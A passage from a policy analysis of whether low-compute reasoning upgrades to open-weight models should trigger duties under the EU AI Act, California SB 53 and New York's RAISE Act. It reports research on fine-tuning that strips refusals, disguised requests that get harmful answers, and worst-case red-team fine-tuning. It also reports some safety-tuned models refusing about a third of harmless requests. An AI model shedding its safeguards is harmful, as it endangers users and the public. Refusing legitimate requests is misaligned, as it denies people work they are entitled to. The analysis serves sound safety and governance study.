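3. Add up everything since the company's release. The second person crosses the line at 6 × 10^23. Had the first stopped just short of a third, a very small addition by the second would have been enough.

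The text can be used to argue for the third reading. If a small modification does not create a new model, then the "original model" is still the company's, and "the modification" is all the training done since. But the criterion concerns a particular modifier and the compute used for "the modification", which more naturally means that person's own work. The third reading would also make the last modifier responsible for data they may never have seen. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this kind of uncertainty to the Commission's lack of a clear definition of a model.

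Separate counting seems right for people who do not know each other, but it is a poor rule for one company that splits a large run into four, or for a group that plans the steps together. The Commission has a starting point for groups, since it usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider of a model developed for the consortium. But the guidelines do not expressly forbid splitting a run.

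The choice hardly matters for cheap upgrades. One chain of upgrades, for example, runs from Qwen through DeepSeek's distilled model and DeepScaleR to Khan and colleagues' adapters. If DeepSeek trained twice on 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, its step took about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. DeepScaleR added about 2 × 10^21, and a day on Khan and colleagues' single A40 added about 6 × 10^18. Together, the three steps come to about 4 per cent of the threshold, nearly all of it from DeepScaleR.

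Adding the modifier's compute to the original model's matters more near 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from recital 111 that fine-tuning compute probably counts towards that threshold, but they do not settle whether it counts when someone other than the provider does the fine-tuning. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modifier does not become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider is responsible only for development that it carries out or commissions. It is therefore unclear whether anyone would have to notify the Commission.

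This gap exists for any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because that figure plus a third of itself is 10^25. A run the size of Tina's could fall into the gap only if the original were within about 5 × 10^18 FLOP of the threshold. That difference is less than one part in a million, which is too small to detect using an estimate with a 30 per cent margin.

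## Does a cheap reasoning upgrade make an open model more dangerous?

A cheap reasoning upgrade probably doesn't make a model as small as Tina much more dangerous. The danger is harder to judge for a leading open-weight model, which is much more capable to begin with, so even a small gain in ability or a small loss of caution could matter more.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes two ways a modifier can increase the risk from a model, which are improving its capabilities and weakening the original developer's safety features. Both can happen by accident. A model that solves more competition problems may be no better at attacking a computer network or advising someone on growing a pathogen, so researchers have to test those abilities separately. They also have to check whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

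### Refusals after harmless training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, and further fine-tuning can undo some of this even when the new examples are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained ordinary LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K maths word problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples. According to the paper, learning a new task can interfere with the internal structure that produces refusals. An alternative method that protects this structure kept much more of the safety behaviour and still reached competitive scores on GSM8K.

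The effect of a run like Tina's is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested their models on mathematics and science, so their results don't show whether Tina became more likely to answer harmful requests. Reinforcement learning changes only a few per cent of a model's token choices in mathematics, so it might weaken refusals less than other training does. But a refusal may also depend on very few tokens, in which case even small changes could weaken it.

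Cheap fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several reasoning models after safety training. These models are larger than Tina's base model but come from the same DeepSeek series.

| Safety training | Model size | Examples | Maths and coding, average (%) | Harmful answers to plain requests (%) | Harmful answers, average with two kinds of disguised request (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
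|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR1 | 7B | 1,000 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| RealSafe | 7B | 15,000 | 58.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 36.0 |
| Improved CoT | 7B | 1,000 | 58.9 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| STAR1 | 32B | 1,000 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| RealSafe | 32B | 15,000 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 16.0 |

After training on 1,000 examples, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4 per cent of plain requests. Disguised requests worked more often, and one kind succeeded 42 per cent of the time against the smaller STAR1 model. Two of the 7B models also began refusing about a third of harmless requests.

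Safety training did little harm to the models' reasoning. In *AdvChain* (2025), the 7B model without extra safety training averages 60.6 per cent on the same three tests, about two points above the table's figures, though the test settings may differ. The paper's own safety training lowered that model's AIME score by two points, equivalent to less than one problem, and raised its MATH500 score slightly. No Qwen3-4B score fell by as much as two points. However, the form of the examples seems to matter. In *SafeChain* (2025), two sets of safety data made 7B and 8B reasoning models safer. The set with written-out reasoning preserved the models' mathematics and coding scores, while the other reduced them.

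A well-meaning modifier could therefore probably restore a model's lost refusals for about the price of the upgrade. The s1 run was about as cheap, and safety examples tend to be shorter than s1's reasoning traces. But the modifier would first have to notice the damage, which will not show up on a mathematics test.

People who want harmful answers have no reason to make the repair, and they don't need a reasoning upgrade to get those answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Some leading open models rarely refuse requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese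 company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it appeared more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open models.

The accidental loss of refusals is thus mainly a problem for people who build ordinary products on a modified model and assume the original safeguards still work. The model's abilities matter more for deliberate misuse.

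### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, more than 100,000 times what the Tina run cost.

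They measured the results against OpenAI's High capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Biology scores rose substantially, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing requests and using a web browser. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

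Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Training the model to imitate examples from a stronger internal model, an approach that had worked for s1 in mathematics, did not help either. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, in which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively.

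According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase biological capability, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

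The study is fairly reassuring about cheap upgrades to models of that kind. If OpenAI's best reinforcement learning barely improved the hacking ability of a model that already reasoned well, a few dollars' worth is unlikely to do more. Extra reasoning had limited value in biology too, where letting the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer produced no further gain. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world, which practicing mathematics does not provide.

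One reason to be cautious about this result is that OpenAI was judging its own release. The training data were also small and incomplete, and the tools were basic, so a determined attacker might have got further. The researchers tested only one model, and open models have since become much better at hacking.

### What larger training runs have added since

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because the two share a base model. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. Its score on exploitation benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, more than doubled.

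The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a similar experience when it built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both before training the version it would release. That version solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks in an internal exploitation test within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the security material and tasks.

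These were large projects by the original developers, so their results don't measure what a nine-dollar adapter could do. But they show that OpenAI's result for hacking does not hold for every open model. Post-training alone can add a great deal of dangerous ability if the base model is strong enough and gets enough of the right training.

Moonshot's figures also raise the question of whether someone else could restore what the developer held back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, reports that models pretrained without hazardous material resist later harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers patch after training. However, Moonshot removed such material only from later stages of training, and its model kept most of the ability. OpenAI roughly halved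 several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. Partial filtering may therefore leave considerable ability that fine-tuning could bring out.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

The best open models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. These figures exclude unreleased models, so open models may be further behind the most capable systems in existence.

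Open models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. In the summer, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened since the summer.

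The estimated gap can depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests. If so, the shorter estimates are too low.

Open models that are a few months behind still have considerable abilities. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had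 no active defenders, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

### The cheap method on a small model and on a large one

Tina's base model is far below this level. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions with four options each, both it and the nine-dollar model scored within about ten percentage points of the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model with so little scientific knowledge would give poor advice on biological weapons, however well it did on AIME. Anyone seeking such advice could download a far better open model for free.

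The same method needs surprisingly little extra computation on a leading open model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion of them on each token. Training an adapter on the s1 traces, with five passes through the data, would take roughly

4 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7) ≈ 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP

which is close to the count for the original s1 run. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, Ergo's weights take up 2.2 terabytes, enough to fill 28 H100s before training even starts. Renting 28 of them costs about $95 an hour at the median price. Training would need more memory than that, and someone able to run a model across dozens of chips, so hundreds of dollars is a more realistic minimum than nine.

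Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from modifying the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But they point out that if just one such group publishes its modified model, people with far less skill can download and run it.

It is less clear that the upgrade would achieve anything. Leading open models already reason well, so a cheap upgrade would add little in mathematics. A worthwhile gain is more likely in a field where the developer neglected the model's abilities or deliberately limited them. In cybersecurity, open models are already highly capable. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

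### How much the upgrade adds to what people already have

Sceptics argue that a cheap upgrade adds little to the tools already available. Their argument concerns marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates compared with existing alternatives. Tse and colleagues write that this risk is minimal if people can already get the same capabilities cheaply elsewhere.

The argument is strong for reasoning upgrades. A user can get part of the gain by changing the prompt or running the base model several times, and can get much more by waiting for the next model. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 about a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of software exploitation, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further in the simulated network attack. The evidence for cheap upgrades comes almost entirely from mathematics and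 science, and none of it suggests a comparable jump in hacking.

The main reply is that small increases add up, so a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. If each of ten releases is 5 per cent more capable than the last, each looks like a minor change, but the tenth is 63 per cent above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern about their own approach and recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. Comparisons with existing models can also be incomplete. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with rivals that had not been fine-tuned in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier relative to them than it was, but also understated what an attacker could already do with those rivals.

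A reasoning upgrade could also give defenders less time to prepare. AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. According to Epoch AI, open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its capability index, in the first part of 2026. At that rate, an upgrade that raised the best open model by one point would shorten the preparation time by about two weeks, which is a real but modest loss.

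The accumulation argument applies better to successive new models than to repeated cheap upgrades of the same one. Each new model can start from a stronger base, whereas drawing out a model's existing abilities eventually stops helping. Longer training made one Tina model worse than the model it started from. The sceptics therefore have the better case on general reasoning.

Their case is weaker where a leading model has a dangerous ability that ordinary use does not reveal. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a well-resourced modifier could get out of it, and treating worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary test before release. Such a test would cover most cheap upgrades, since they cost far less than OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend. It could not fully cover later training on the outputs of a stronger model that did not exist at the time of the test.

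## Can a compute threshold for modifications be defended or repaired?

Most cheap reasoning upgrades seem to do little harm at present, so a rule that ignores them also does little harm. A stronger defense of the EU's one-third criterion is that it is easy to apply and exempts a very large number of people from the rules. The claim that using a third of the original compute marks a significant change in the model is harder to defend.

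### Cost, certainty and numbers

Modifiers can usually tell whether they fall below the threshold from what they spent on compute. The lowest threshold that normally applies is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the compute at which a model counts as general-purpose. That much training costs about $37,000 on H100 chips running at half their peak speed and rented at $2 per chip per hour. Someone who has spent a few hundred dollars doesn't need to check further or know how the original developer trained the model. The European Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check because so many people have to check them, and a test of the model's abilities would be much harder for a student or a two-person company. The Commission has kept the right to assess individual cases, but in practice a small modifier can rely on the threshold.

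The number of people and organisations modifying models is a good reason for caution. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. If a tenth of the models on Hugging Face had each made a different person or organisation a provider, there would have been 90,000 providers to supervise. Many could avoid the technical documentation by releasing their models as open source, but they would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A student who had trained an adapter on 7,000 public maths problems would have to write both.

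Williams and colleagues expect that some small developers would leave the market under such duties and others would ignore them. The researchers would put duties on a modifier only if the modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. Very few of the models on Hugging Face are likely to meet the first condition.

The Commission also defends the criterion as a rule for the future, when modifications may use more compute. Developers are putting more compute into post-training. But the criterion compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original model, so the number of new providers will rise only if compute for modifications grows faster than compute for pretraining. The criterion also does not apply to a model's original developer, and the original developers ran the large post-training projects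 behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule for rare cases can still be worth having, but this one does not cover small runs, which are getting cheaper.

Defenders of the threshold can also argue that the original provider can foresee the effects of modifications below it. I find this the weakest of the practical arguments. The Commission says only that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk, which does not imply that the provider can foresee the effects of every modification below it. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss suggests that a developer can anticipate a good deal of elicitation, but not later training on a future model's outputs. Williams and colleagues also doubt that original developers can predict every risky modification.

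Under the AI Act, only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The developer of a small open model has no such duty, even if it could easily find the latent ability. So if the original provider is responsible for low-compute changes, nobody has to look for them in most open models. This matters little while those models are weak.

### Whether a third marks a significant change

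The Commission bases the figure on an expectation that a model modified with this much compute will change significantly. It cites no experiment in support. The scaling laws allow a rough check for the simplest case, in which the modifier continues the original pretraining with a third more compute. By the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 11 per cent, which means that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). A third more compute then multiplies the loss by

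(4/3)^(−0.05) ≈ 0.986

and so lowers it by about 1.4 per cent. Training on a new kind of data, such as a language the model barely knows, could change it much more. But more of the same training would be an odd reason to call it a new model.

Researchers sometimes express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same result. Continuing pretraining with a third more compute gives a gain of at most about 1.33. Most of the post-training improvements in a study by Davidson and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, gave gains of more than 5, although some of them did not involve fine-tuning. If a gain of 1.33 is significant, a gain of 5 presumably is too.

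Pistillo and Villalobos offer some evidence for a lower figure. They find that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. A statistically significant gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small, and few people would call a model new because it had improved by 2 per cent.

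They also report a general view that fine-tuning rarely adds much general capability, although it can have large effects on narrow tasks. A short run is therefore unlikely to make a model competent at a much wider range of tasks, which helps the Commission because compute may then be a tolerable guide to changes in generality. Compute is a worse guide to changes in capabilities or systemic risk, either of which can also make a modifier a provider.

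A compute threshold can exclude a small training run that matters and include a large one that changes little. The s1 run is the closest example of the first error because its gain in mathematics was large for so little compute, though better competition mathematics is not obviously something a regulator should worry about. A clearer example would be a short run that gave a leading open model a dangerous skill its developer had held back. The evidence on low-compute upgrades contains no such case so far.

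Extra compute can also bring little improvement, as the larger s1 run and the longer Tina runs showed. These runs were all far too small to reach the threshold, but a company could train on trillions of tokens, fail to improve the model, and still become a provider.

The two errors have different consequences. A modifier caught unnecessarily usually has to document only the modification, which is a nuisance, although the burden is heavy if the original model has systemic risk. Compute works well as a first filter for models above the threshold, but a low-compute modification that the criterion misses may get no further check, because the only one left is the Commission's discretion to look at individual cases.

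Other thresholds have the same two faults. A 2025 expert report to California's governor found that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

### Other possible triggers

Williams and colleagues compare about a dozen facts that could trigger duties for a modifier. They write that an ideal trigger would be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. The table gives their assessment of the main candidates, and in the last column I apply each one to the Tina run.

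| Trigger | In its favour | Main drawbacks | Would it catch the nine-dollar run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure; picks those with most resources | Poor proxy for risk | Only if a large company did it |
| Control over the weights | Easy to measure; picks those more able to reduce risk | May penalise open models unfairly | Yes, with every other fine-tuned download |
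| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; modifiers can stop just below | No |
| Type of modification | Easy to measure; altered safety features are a fair sign of some risks | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques escape | Yes, if the type is any fine-tuning |
| Compute used | Easy to measure; tends to pick those with most resources | Misses cheap changes; modifiers can stop just below | No |
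| Amount of training data | Finer-grained than the type of modification | Misses small datasets and changes made without fine-tuning | No |
| Kind of training data, such as weapons material | Aims at particular risks | Hard to separate from ordinary science | No |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Needs testing, after the modification | Depends on the test |
| Rise in the cost of each answer | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Fits only some modifications; no settled scaling laws | Possibly |
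| Original model's compute or size | May be a good proxy for risk; easy to measure if disclosed | Ignores what the modifier did | Not on a small model |
| Original developer's lack of controls | Encourages modifiers to choose models with controls | May penalise open models unfairly | Yes |

None of these meets all four requirements. The triggers that would certainly catch the Tina run would also catch almost everyone who fine-tunes an open model. A trigger based on the cost of each answer is an exception, because reinforcement learning doubled the average length of a model's answers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and a modifier can measure answer length in an afternoon. But Khan and colleagues found with Llama that a model can also write more without reasoning better, and modifiers could easily avoid a trigger based on length by training the model to be brief.

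The type of training data deserves more attention than it usually gets. Training a model on 1,000 examples about pathogens is quite different from training it on 1,000 algebra problems, even though both may use the same amount of compute. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that security material in training does affect a model's hacking ability. But Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has a clean way to separate weapons-related biology from the rest of biology.

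### Loopholes, and staying just under the line

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds and adjust the count. They look at four ways to get a more capable model without a matching rise in counted compute, with the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in mind:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer with a model just below a threshold can improve it by fine-tuning instead of training a larger one. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute.
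- **Reusing a trained model to train another**, as in distillation. This can save up to about ten times the compute, and they want regulators to allow for the saving.
- **Expanding a model**, by building a larger model on top of one that is already trained. They put the saving at 20 to 76 per cent.
- **Using more compute for each answer.** Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

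These adjustments could matter to a company near a threshold, but they would make very little difference for cheap upgrades. If the EU lowered its threshold from a third to 15 per cent, the Tina run would still be about 4,800 times too small and the s1 run about 44,000 times too small. If regulators also multiplied the s1 compute by ten because the examples came from a stronger model, it would still be more than 4,000 times too small. Only the largest adjustment for extra compute per answer would nearly close the gap for Tina, but that adjustment is for a model that uses 100,000 times the usual compute per answer, and Tina uses far less.

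*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and that saves the company money. It describes three ways to do this under the AI Act: staying outside its scope, fitting into an exemption, and staying out of a more heavily regulated category. The paper's example of the third is a 2001 Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck, a category with easier environmental rules. Imported light trucks were subject to a tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats, which made them light trucks again.

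The Tina team kept their run small to save money, not to avoid the threshold, and they used far less compute than the threshold. The rule does not cover cheap runs like this one, and stricter enforcement against avoidance would not change that.

A company planning to use 35 per cent of the original compute, however, could stop at 32 per cent. Cutting compute weakens a model, as Heim and Koessler point out, but a cut this small weakens it very little. The company could also replace some reinforcement learning with training on another model's published answers, which the Commission leaves out of the count. Or it could pay the original provider to do the training. The provider would then remain responsible, so the public would lose less.

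Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add 17 per cent to development costs. A modifier of an ordinary model should pay far less, because its duties cover only the modification. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest when the original model has systemic risk, because exceeding the threshold then brings the full set of safety duties. Little avoidance of the Act had been documented when Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025, so the prediction that modifiers will avoid it is based on how firms have behaved under other laws.

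### Counting the original training too

American states have mostly set a single threshold for the whole model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was an exception because it had a separate test for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

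A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is about 30 per cent of the original compute for a model just above 10^26, close to the EU's third, but only 10 per cent for a model at 3 × 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter relative to the original as models grow, whereas the EU's stays at a third. The dollar test would have made no difference for some time, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $33 million at $2 an hour for an H100 running at half speed, which is above the dollar threshold.

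California's current law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), dates from September 2025 and has no separate test for modifications. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Most duties fall only on companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold at the time.

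New York first tried to cover distillation as well. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the original version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model or its outputs, if the training compute cost more than $5 million and the smaller model had similar or equivalent capabilities.

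An amendment removed that clause. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeals the earlier version and adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Under that definition, a model trained on a frontier model's outputs is covered only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations, because training on a model's outputs does not modify that model.

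The clause would not have affected cheap upgrades anyway. Training s1 cost about $20, and even if Gemini was a frontier model, s1 was much less capable. But the clause was a rare attempt to treat a model's teacher as legally relevant, and it would have applied to large companies that copy frontier models at a fraction of the original cost.

### The same nine-dollar run under each rule

Let C be the compute used to train the original model and m the compute used to modify it. The main tests are then:

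- EU criterion: m > C/3
- SB 1047: C > 10^26 and m ≥ 3 × 10^25, plus the dollar tests
- SB 53 and RAISE: C + m > 10^26

The Tina run used about 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training an adapter for Amazon's Ergo on the s1 examples would take about the same amount, so the figure is realistic for a very large model too, although the memory would cost more than nine dollars. The table applies this figure to a small model trained with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP and to a hypothetical open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

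| Rule | Small model | Very large open model |
|---|---|---|
| EU criterion | Not met; run is 10,600 times too small | Not met; run is 7.7 million times too small |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not met; original is too small | Not met; run is 5.8 million times too small |
| RAISE distillation clause (repealed) | Not met; cost is far below $5 million | Not met; cost is far below $5 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE today | Not met; total is 590 times too small | Met; the modified model is a frontier model |

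Under cumulative counting, whether a modified model crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends largely on the base model's training compute, C, and not on the compute the modifier adds, m. If C is already above 10^26, then C + m is too, even if m is a single training step that makes the model worse. If C is 1.7 × 10^23, the modifier would have to add almost 10^26 FLOP, about 590 times the original training. A modifier who did that would in effect have trained a frontier model, and the choice of base model would hardly matter. A cumulative total is therefore useful for identifying powerful models, but it contains almost no information about a small modification.

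California's legislators seem to have avoided the absurd result for hobbyists by defining the developer separately. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute for it to meet the definition. On the natural reading, a hobbyist who used 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP is not a frontier developer, even if the resulting model is a frontier model. New York's law uses the same wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads that law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The firm's list of exclusions does not mention fine-tuning.

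This reading also creates a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used more than 10^26, so the model has no frontier developer. Counting inherited compute toward the second company's total would close the gap, and the wording about modifying "a preceding foundation model" might support that. But then the hobbyist inherits 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and becomes a frontier developer too. To include the second company and exclude the hobbyist, the definition would need a minimum for the modifier's own compute, as SB 1047 had.

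Even on the broader reading, the hobbyist would face only modest obligations. A frontier developer in California without $500 million in revenue does not need to publish a safety framework. It must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The AGORA text does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts.

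These definitions may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and it collected comments until June 2026 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department has to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour a compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, treats which companies to cover as a question California has yet to settle. It also counts New York and Illinois among the states that have followed California's approach.

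In November 2026 California announced recommendations for stricter AI rules (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, "all" could include companies that modify other people's models, however much compute they use. These are proposals, and the existing definitions still apply.

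### Lowering the number

The obvious repair is to lower the EU's one-third threshold to a fraction that low-compute upgrades would exceed. The developers of s1 trained all the weights of an existing model on 23.5 million tokens, counting repeats. If the original model had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold would have to be below about 1 in 770,000 to cover s1.

A threshold at that level would also catch a company that trained the same model three times through on 16,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each. It would catch most translation, medical and legal versions of the model, and most attempts to make it safer. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pretraining compute, which is more than 7,000 times the threshold. Cheap reasoning upgrades use little compute even by the standards of fine-tuning, so any compute threshold low enough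 to catch them would also catch larger, routine runs.

Lowering a cumulative threshold works no better. To include the small model used in the Tina calculation, California would have to cut its threshold from 10^26 to below 1.7 × 10^23, close to the level at which the EU treats a model as general-purpose. Any modification of a model above the new threshold would then produce a covered model. The revenue test would exempt small companies from most of the duties, but it would also exempt most of the people who make cheap upgrades.

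A combined rule is more promising. Regulators could attach duties to a modification only if the original model exceeded a high compute threshold and the modification was of a listed type, such as training on security exploits or removing safety features. This rule would not cover Tina, which seems right for a model that scores near guessing level on hard science questions. It would also apply to far fewer people. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. There are more now, but they are a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. Regulators would need to update the list regularly, and an unlisted kind of training could still bring out a dangerous ability by accident.

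Williams and colleagues suggest adding a more general criterion, which could apply to anyone with reason to believe that a modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Most people who fine-tune a model on school mathematics could quickly tell whether they meet it. Someone who trains a leading model to exploit software flaws would find it harder to claim they didn't know the risk. But the rule would lose some of the certainty that makes it attractive now, because people near the boundary would have to guess how a regulator would judge them.

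Legislators have tended to choose certainty. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final bill replaced this test with plain compute and dollar figures. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Pistillo and Villalobos record that his veto message questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks. A year later California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure.

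## Could regulators measure the change in the model instead?

Regulators could test a model before and after a modification and compare the results. Researchers have worked out several ways to do this, but none is ready for regulators to use in deciding who has legal duties.

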